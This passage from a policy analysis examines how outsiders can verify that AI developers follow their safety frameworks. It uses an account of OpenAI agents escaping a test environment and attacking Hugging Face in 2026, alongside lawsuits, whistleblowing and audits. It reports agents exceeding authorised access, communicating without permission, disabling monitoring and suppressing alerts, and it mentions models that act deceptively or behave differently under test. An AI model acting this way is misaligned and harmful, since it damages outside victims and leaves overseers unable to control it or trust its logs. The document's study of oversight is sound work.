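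SB 53 avoids part of this problem because its scope depends on computing power and revenue, and OpenAI openly accepts that the law covers it. But training compute is among the things companies disclose least, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company near the threshold is covered. Developers also have discretion within their own frameworks. OpenAI decides whether a model is autonomous enough to need extra safeguards, and whether assigning a risk tier is practicable. An outsider who notices a missing safeguard or tier therefore cannot easily tell whether OpenAI broke its rule or decided the rule didn't apply, just as with an employer that has no bias audit on its website.

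### From publishing a framework to following it

Outsiders can reliably check whether a developer has published a framework, and the largest American developers now have. But judging whether a framework is adequate takes expertise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. A framework with these weaknesses may still be lawful under SB 53.

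Checking whether a developer follows its framework usually requires access to the company. The Midas Project found its two cases by comparing OpenAI's documents with one another, which detects only violations that leave public inconsistencies. If OpenAI had published a loss-of-control tier for Astra without running any tests, the Midas Project would have had no missing tier to report. The method also favours developers with vague frameworks and short safety reports, because critics have few statements to compare. A lack of allegations against such a developer doesn't mean that it behaves better than OpenAI.

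The Future of Life Institute, which compiles the scores, faces the same limit. It acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It doesn't grade companies' spending on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company can also score well on publication and still have serious trouble internally. OpenAI had a published framework when its agent broke into Hugging Face, and the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

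A missing document can be more informative than a published one. Suppose that half of all developers test carefully in private, and that 99 per cent of the careful ones and 95 per cent of the careless ones publish a framework, since writing one takes little effort. Finding a framework would raise the chance that a developer is careful only from 50 to 51 per cent, while finding none would lower it to about 17 per cent.

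Publication would be stronger evidence that a developer is careful if careless developers found it harder to do. Suppose developers had to publish test results in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them, and 90 per cent of careful developers but only 40 per cent of careless ones could do so. Meeting that duty would raise the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 69 per cent. Companies in the transparency index often published too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their results.

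## What investigations and disclosures reveal about conduct inside AI developers

The Midas Project found missing risk tiers by comparing OpenAI's published documents, but that method could not have uncovered the Hugging Face hack. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents left a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the State of California have all since described the incident, making it the best-documented case of how a frontier developer detects its own failures.

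### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had had a security incident. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

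The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit that November, gives a different account. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only days later, after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI found out from its own alert and informed Hugging Face. Under either account, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI, so it might never have come if the agents had stopped after attacking Hugging Face.

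The two companies made the connection by matching their records. OpenAI couldn't alter Hugging Face's records, and staying silent would have been risky once Hugging Face had the server address. OpenAI's prompt announcement is therefore weak evidence that it would disclose an incident nobody else could trace.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs, as it acknowledges in the technical report and in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

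| Date | What people or monitoring systems at OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents probing the internal network during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
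| 5 July | An alert led staff to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

If this account is right, OpenAI failed to recognise the danger, but nobody deliberately hid it. The people who saw the agents' messages in May were not the ones who had to judge in July whether the tests were safe. A fine for failing to report an incident can't make a company report something it hasn't understood, though it may give the company a reason to look harder. SB 53 could instead discourage companies from looking, because its 15-day reporting deadline starts when an incident is discovered, and a developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer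 incidents to report.

In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but says it is judging them with hindsight. It is up to the court to determine what managers knew in June and early July.

OpenAI already had much of the evidence in its own files. After the attack, it used an improved monitoring system to search the models' written reasoning from earlier training. It found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. An agent's misconduct usually leaves a log, so an examiner with full access might find a good deal that the developer missed.

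However, OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so the monitor may work less well on other kinds of misconduct. The logs may also become less reliable. Boone reports that the lawsuit cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Other AI executives soon pressed OpenAI for details, and it promised a public technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research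 groups, published their own study of the models' behaviour.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta still announced a formal investigation in September, after these publications, and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Other authorities had apparently issued subpoenas earlier, since Law360 headlined its story *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

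In the 16 November complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In the parts of his statement quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Boone and Barmann, 2026), he doesn't dispute the figure of 80. Companies often negotiate over what a subpoena covers and may have lawful grounds for withholding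 some documents, so incomplete answers don't prove that OpenAI was concealing violations.

The subpoena guaranteed that the state would examine OpenAI, but the chance of finding a violation still depended on what the company handed over. The inquiry did obtain a figure that was missing from OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack. Legal powers can evidently extract more information than public pressure does, even from a company that resists.

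The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices and prosecutors can in principle use it to pursue violations of other statutes. The complaint's opening accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which resembles a violation of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but it doesn't connect the accusation to that law. Neither Boone nor Barmann mentions an SB 53 claim.

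*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials considered the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the law did not require OpenAI to report it. The only clause likely to apply covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the state made a mistake by adopting a narrower law after Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047.

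The unfair competition law's fines are small, at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count far more violations, for instance one for every customer whom OpenAI misled. OpenAI probably has more to fear from an order to surrender profits or change how it tests models. Other developers now know that the state can sue over an incident that SB 53 didn't require them to report, which should lead them to expect worse consequences from a visible accident. They have learned less about the risk of hiding an accident, because this investigation began with one that the victim had already announced.

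### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on Euronews reporting. The requests also cover the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. The AI Office sent them because it judged that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

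Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc.

Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic therefore wanted more information than the developers had volunteered. This shows that a developer can publish a long technical report and still leave out facts that a regulator considers essential. It doesn't show that the disclosures were misleading, since investigators nearly always want more than a company publishes.

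The requests went to two companies that had disclosed incidents, but under Kaplow and Shavell's model it is better to examine companies that report nothing. If that pattern continues, developers will learn that they can avoid investigation by not disclosing incidents.

### Why OpenAI paused training and shelved a model

OpenAI also limited its own work after the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that on 18 August the company announced a pause in some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives a longer list of measures, including a second pause. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after it found that a research model had gained limited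 access to the internet.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the tests found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It also describes its pause in training and evaluation as harmful to its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), though no outsider has measured the effect.

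Conscience or professional standards could explain this restraint, but so could several kinds of self-interest. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, and testing continued. When a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI halted work on its best models for 11 days. If a constant norm had governed both decisions, OpenAI should have responded more strongly in May. By September, however, it understood how dangerous such an escape could be and knew that prosecutors, customers and rivals were watching. Either conscience informed by the new knowledge or concern about the scrutiny could explain the halt, so the comparison can't separate norms from deterrence.

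Earlier investigations did not prevent the attack. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI in June over user safety, data practices and child protection. But those inquiries gave OpenAI little reason to expect questions about its test environments. The August pause came before California announced its investigation of the attack, although OpenAI's lawyers could easily have foreseen one. The September pause began in the same month as that announcement, and Reuters reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra before California had served its subpoena. The subpoena therefore can't have caused the September pause or the shelving, but the investigation might have.

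Fear of liability would explain the pauses well. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is an offence only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. That defence would be much weaker after a second attack of the same kind. Fear of liability might also explain the shelved release, because a plaintiff could use a failed alignment test as evidence that OpenAI knew the model was unsafe.

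Hutchins regarded OpenAI's first announcement as publicity more than an apology. OpenAI had confidentially filed in June to sell shares to the public, so it also had investors to reassure. Concern for reputation can explain why OpenAI announced its August pause, since a secret pause would not have helped its reputation. It less easily explains why OpenAI disclosed the shelved model, because that news reassured people that OpenAI enforces its standards but also revealed that it had built a model that failed to meet them.

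In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a further reason for the pause. Early evidence suggested that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, so the pause may have been partly legal compliance rather than entirely voluntary. If so, it is mildly encouraging evidence about SB 53, because OpenAI complied even though no inspector had checked whether Astra was near the threshold.

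Staff may also have made restraint more attractive to OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman discussed a coordinated pause with rival laboratories after employees had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings. A manager with no safety concerns might still pause training to keep scarce researchers. The article also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing some training could have freed capacity for customers.

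OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the best evidence that norms influenced its conduct, because it ran the alignment tests itself and few outsiders would have known if it had interpreted the results leniently. Fear of another public incident explains the pauses at least as well as norms do. Most plausibly, OpenAI already had people who took safety seriously, and the attack gave them the influence to stop work they had previously failed to stop. If so, developers that haven't had a public accident may show less restraint than OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, even if their staff care just as much about safety.

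### Why known incidents don't give a violation rate

The figure of 80 losses of control can't show how often OpenAI breaks safety rules. Losing control of an agent isn't necessarily a violation, and the state didn't consider even the Hugging Face attack reportable under SB 53. The figure also lacks a denominator, so the rate could be 8 per cent if there were 1,000 tests or 0.0008 per cent if there were 10 million. It can't be compared with other developers' figures either, because there is no common definition of losing control. One company might count every agent that reaches a blocked website, and another only those that attack someone.

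The public record also has a selection bias. It mostly contains incidents that reached someone outside the company or that the developer chose to disclose. The count of 80 came from an investigation, but that investigation began because one incident had a victim. The record omits incidents that the developer missed and those it found but never disclosed.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 incidents in a year, and 20 of them affect outsiders, who notice. Of the other 980, the developer detects half and discloses a tenth of those, or 49. The public then knows about 69 incidents, of which about 29 per cent affected outsiders, compared with 2 per cent of all incidents. Anyone judging from the known cases would underestimate the number of incidents and overestimate the share that affect outsiders.

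If the developer then began disclosing half of the incidents it detected, the public count would rise from 69 to 265 without any change in safety. Newspapers would probably report a crisis, and a rival that disclosed nothing would look more careful. Better monitoring also raises the count. OpenAI has invested heavily in monitoring since July, so it may report more incidents in 2027 even if its agents escape less often.

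Developers may also be selective about which incidents they volunteer. American companies that disclosed their own environmental violations mostly chose minor ones, and an AI developer could likewise publish its harmless escapes and withhold those that suggest negligence. A developer could instead disclose only dramatic incidents because it thought the small ones weren't worth reporting. Without a random sample of the developer's logs, outsiders can't tell which bias is larger.

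## Employees, auditors and suppliers as sources of information on AI developers

Several groups each know part of what happens in an AI developer's internal testing, though no single outsider knows as much about it as employers and banks know about taxable income. Employees see the work, auditors can ask for files, and suppliers, customers and victims keep records of their own dealings with the company.

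### Why large firms struggle to keep secrets

Employers and workers can both gain from understating wages, but *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) explains why firms with many employees can rarely do so undetected. A large firm needs accurate books to run its business, and any employee who has seen them can show the tax agency the true figures.

Their model starts with a firm whose employees can all commit to silence. That firm reports no wages and pays no tax. Kleven and colleagues then give each employee a small chance of revealing the books anyway, because of a quarrel with the boss, a guilty conscience or a slip. If n people know about the evasion and each independently reveals it with probability q, then

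detection probability = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With 50 insiders and q at 2 per cent, the chance that the evasion is exposed is about 64 per cent. Under the 20 per cent penalty used earlier, evasion becomes unprofitable when that chance reaches about 83 per cent, which takes 89 insiders. A firm with more employees than that pays its taxes even if the agency audits only after a tip.

The formula makes secret violations look risky for an AI developer too. In the earlier example with a $10 million gain, a $1 million fine and a $100 million reputational loss, six insiders are enough to deter the violation. But this result assumes that insiders act independently, that they understand what they have seen, and that every report leads to a penalty.

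Colleagues share managers, a workplace culture and an opinion of the regulator, so they will often stay silent together. If 50 insiders each have an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent. If instead there is an even chance that staff trust management and nobody reports, and each insider otherwise has a 4 per cent chance of reporting, the average is still 2 per cent but the chance of detection falls to about 44 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if insiders report only during a serious rift, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening and gives each of them a 20 per cent chance of reporting. People may also leave reporting to someone else. If doubling the group to 100 halves each person's chance of reporting to 1 per cent, the chance of detection does not increase.

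A developer can also limit how many people know. In another version of the model, employees know only about their own pay, and the firm misreports the wages of a few of its highest-paid people while reporting everyone else's honestly. Kleven and colleagues compare this with illegal tax shelters, which only a few key accountants understand. A decision to skip a dangerous-capability test might involve five people. If each had a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, the probability of detection would be just under 10 per cent. Restricting access to an unreleased model protects it from theft but also reduces the number of potential witnesses.

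Tips about tax evasion are also easier to prove than tips about AI developers. A firm that cheats on its payroll still has an accurate set of books, but a developer that skips a test may leave only a gap in a log and a few ambiguous messages. If the authority can prove a third of the tips it gets from insiders, the 64 per cent falls to 21 per cent.

### What employees have revealed about corporate fraud

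Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees exposed more frauds at large American companies than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did. They read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

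Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to access, since employees come across evidence in their normal work. However, the researchers could study only exposed frauds, so the 17 per cent figure does not measure how often employees who know about a fraud report it.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where these rewards are most likely, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between industries, though such adjustments are never complete.

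*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence that rewards cause more reports. It uses appeal court decisions that made rewards under the same law more generous in only some parts of the United States. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9 per cent more whistleblower lawsuits. The extra cases were apparently not frivolous, because the Justice Department investigated for longer and a larger share ended in settlements. Employees were also no less likely to have raised the problem inside the company first.

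Rewards for whistleblowers may prevent fraud as well as expose it. Since 2010 the SEC has paid them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. They couldn't observe hidden fraud directly, so they used a score that predicts misstatements from a company's accounts. This avoids counting only the frauds that somebody caught, but companies could have improved their scores without becoming more honest.

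Companies also misreported their finances less and planned their taxes less aggressively for at least two years after the year an employee accused them, according to Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that all 317 companies in the study had faced official complaints of retaliation. The results may therefore not apply to reports that stayed anonymous or never led to a dispute.

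Employees who speak out often face retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 per cent of named whistleblowers said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. That figure comes from only 17 people, but the much larger study by Dey and colleagues also found that retaliation was common, with employees reporting none in only 21 per cent of cases. Whistleblowers' yearly income later fell by up to 8.6 per cent, or about $6,500, while the expected reward was about $140,000.

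For an ordinary employee, that reward covers more than 20 years of lost income. An AI researcher earning $500,000 would lose $43,000 a year at the same rate, so the reward would cover little more than three years. A reward large enough to persuade a nurse or an accountant may therefore be too small to persuade the people who run dangerous-capability tests.

### Company shares and the price of speaking

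Many AI employees own shares in their company, but this gives them only a tiny stake in its violations. Someone who owns 0.01 per cent of a developer gains about $1,000 from a violation worth $10 million. They would lose more if reporting the violation lowered the share price. *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* found an average fall of 2.8 per cent over five days, which would cost an employee with $2 million in shares about $56,000.

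AI companies can use their power over employees' shares to discourage criticism. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

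Other companies may have used stock to discourage employees from reporting misconduct. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options when the companies were misreporting their finances. Those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowers. Sloan (2016), in a published reply, called the evidence largely circumstantial. AI companies have an innocent reason to grant shares, since they compete for scarce researchers, but generous grants could still discourage employees from reporting misconduct.

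### Legal protection for AI employees

SB 53 bans retaliation against whistleblowers but offers them no reward. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on its response, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues). An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover legal fees. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

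Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects warnings about danger only if the danger is catastrophic. This limit matters less for the duties discussed here, because the law also protects reports of its own violations. A safety tester can report that managers ignored the published framework without showing that 50 people might die. But an engineer outside the safety team who notices the same thing has no protection under SB 53 and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

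Insiders in the EU can report directly to the AI Office, and EU law protects more people. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, written before SB 53 passed, notes that the EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers suppliers, customers, shareholders and outside evaluators as well as employees. The directive also protects people who go public after other channels fail, and it sets deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond. If a company penalizes a whistleblower, it must prove that the report was not the reason. The directive doesn't require member states to pay rewards either.

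Two American proposals would go further than SB 53 in some respects. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI employees who reveal a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. An amendment to the annual defence bill would extend nearly identical protection to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues regard these as the best proposals so far but see significant gaps. Both would protect people from retaliation but would not pay them for reporting.

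Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says the dismissal was unconnected to her objection and accuses her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide that speaking up is too risky. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that whistleblower protection introduced after the Enron scandal led employees to expose more fraud. Their sample covers only about the first two years of that protection, so they could have missed a slow effect.

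California could add a reward, but its penalty cap would keep the reward small. Thirty per cent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. A case with a single penalty at the cap wouldn't qualify under the SEC's rules, which require more than $1 million. In the EU, 10 per cent of a $600 million fine would be $60 million. Kleven and colleagues show that if the reward is a tenth of all the money the agency recovers, an employee stays silent only if they personally get at least a tenth of the benefit from the evasion, so at most ten employees would stay silent.

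Large rewards could also attract false accusations. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* concludes from a theoretical model that when retaliation is severe, rewards should be larger and penalties for lying tougher, and that courts must be accurate enough to tell honest reports from false ones. Courts may find this difficult when the dispute is over whether a developer interpreted its own framework correctly. An authority also needs staff to read the tips. The SEC received more than 52,000 tips in ten years and paid 214 whistleblowers.

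A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative found that AI insiders often don't know how to report a problem, and that few trust the government to handle a complex report competently. The Initiative suggests requiring companies to show that 90 per cent of a random sample of employees can answer most questions about their reporting rights. An authority could check this without seeing any secret research.

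### Auditors with access to internal files

Auditors can examine a company without waiting for an employee to risk reporting it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects model weights and how managers make safety decisions.

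Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company, and is recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so a developer could still mislead its auditor even in a good audit.

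To reach the higher levels, auditors would need to see inside models, study how the company trained them, learn how it divides its computing power and interview staff. Computing records could show whether a developer gave its safety tests the resources it promised. Employees may feel safer answering an auditor's direct question than filing a complaint. An audit is less likely to find a problem in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

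Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with new checks after a major release or serious incident, and with automated monitoring in between. This would make it harder for a developer to get away with behaving well only during a scheduled audit.

Developers have good reason to worry about secrecy, because each outsider with access to a model could leak it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors inspect the most sensitive material on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements, or having AI tools summarise it. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. But a summary would be weaker evidence if the developer controlled the tool that wrote it.

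The cost of auditors is easier to justify for large companies. A team of 20 auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the American threshold of $500 million, but 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Delaying a release for an audit could cost much more than the auditors' fees, which is a reason to let auditors work alongside the developer from an early stage.

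Auditor capture is a more serious problem. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who kept quiet, and gained no detectable business elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would limit moves between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients, as Gujarat did when it paid auditors from a central fund. A supervisory body could withdraw auditors' accreditation.

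Tougher duties seem to change how auditors behave. After an October 2002 standard gave American accountants more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. But the Enron and WorldCom scandals had just frightened the profession, so the standard may not explain all of the increase.

The remaining objection to auditing is that too few people can do it. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and groups of specialist firms that pool their expertise, but they warn that rapid growth could lower quality. They also want safe harbours to protect auditors and researchers from legal action if they acted in good faith and followed accepted practice. This would matter most to small organisations that can't afford a dispute with a developer. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could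 gain from mandatory audits.

AI companies, their evaluators and the state hire from the same small pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists one writer who has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another who has joined Anthropic and an adviser now at OpenAI. People who move between these jobs bring knowledge that regulators badly need, but they may hesitate to offend a future employer.

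Like the California legislature, the Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks, but it also calls on government to verify companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues say California must strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will have to trust many claims it can't verify.

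In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One specialist told CIO Dive that this was a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies, as Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Campaign groups also called on the US Senate to make independent audits mandatory, in a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

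The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill described in the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on the companies for business and, if present every day, would see work that nobody had prepared for inspection. But an evaluator who spends years beside the same engineers may come to share their view of what is acceptable. The government could reduce this risk by moving evaluators between companies, though each would then have to learn a new system. It would also have to compete with the developers' salaries to hire evaluators.

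### What suppliers, customers and victims can confirm

Businesses that deal with a developer keep their own records, but each set covers only a small part of the developer's conduct.

| Outsider | What its own records contain | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | How many chips the developer rented, and when | What the developer used them for |
| Chip maker | How many chips it sold, and to whom | Who uses them now, and for what |
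| External evaluator | Which model version it tested, when, and the results | Tests the developer ran alone, and how managers used the results |
| Business customer | Documents it received, and how the released model behaved | Unreleased models and internal tests |
| Victim of an incident | Its own server logs and losses | What the developer knew, and often whose model was responsible |

Cloud records would be most useful for checking whether a law applies to a company. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A company that rented that much computing power but denied having a frontier model would need to explain how it had used the chips. The records alone couldn't prove the denial false, because the company might have trained several smaller models or spent the time answering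 customers' questions.

Cloud companies would be much less useful for checking safety tests. A test can take a tiny fraction of the computing power that training does, and a cloud company can see that a chip is busy but not whether the developer is testing for dangerous capabilities or fixing a bug. It could learn more by inspecting its customers' work, but that would threaten the customers' secrets and their users' privacy.

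Some suppliers also have reasons to protect the developer. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic, and each sells computing power to the company it invested in. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so for much of its work there is no outside supplier to ask.

External evaluators are better suited to checking the duties in SB 53. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that developers must describe the role of any third-party evaluators in the report that accompanies a new model. The state could ask each named evaluator which version it tested and when. If a developer says that outsiders tested the final model in June, but the evaluator received only an earlier version, the state would find the discrepancy without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

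Customers can require information about safety in their contracts. A hospital or bank might require a developer to report any change to its safety tests, and could sue if the developer lied. Insurers also have a reason to want this information, because they pay if something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. But an insurer would need to send its own inspectors instead of relying on the developer's answers.

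Victims have the strongest motive to report an incident, as Hugging Face did. But they can report it only after the damage is done, and they may not know who launched the attack. To help trace attacks to their source, a regulator could require developers to record the internet addresses their agents use, then compare those records with victims' logs.

### Whether automated compliance creates trustworthy records

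AI systems can do some of the work of complying with AI rules. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect these systems to run safety tests, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They propose that some rules take effect only when AI tools can do the required tasks cheaply enough. They also argue that using such tools properly may itself be evidence of compliance.

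Developers have less reason to break a safety rule when compliance costs less. If automation cut the saving from skipping a test from $10 million to $500,000, a 50 per cent chance of a $1 million fine would be enough to cancel it out. But a developer that fears a bad result and the delay that would follow still has a reason to skip the test, even if running it costs little. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulation can remain costly after companies have automated much of the paperwork.

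An automatic log is trustworthy only if the developer can't choose what goes into it. Suppose a model passes a safety test one time in five. A developer that runs the test 20 times has a 99 per cent chance of at least one pass, and automation makes the extra runs easy. The log must therefore record every run, including failures. As each entry is made, the developer could send an outside body its digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the entry. This would expose later changes, but not a false entry or a test run outside the system.

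Records sent outside the company as soon as they are created would be the closest equivalent to a bank's report to the tax agency. An authority could search them with its own AI tools, which would make inspections cheaper. But the developer's systems would still produce the records, and AI agents might interfere with them, as they did with OpenAI's monitoring.

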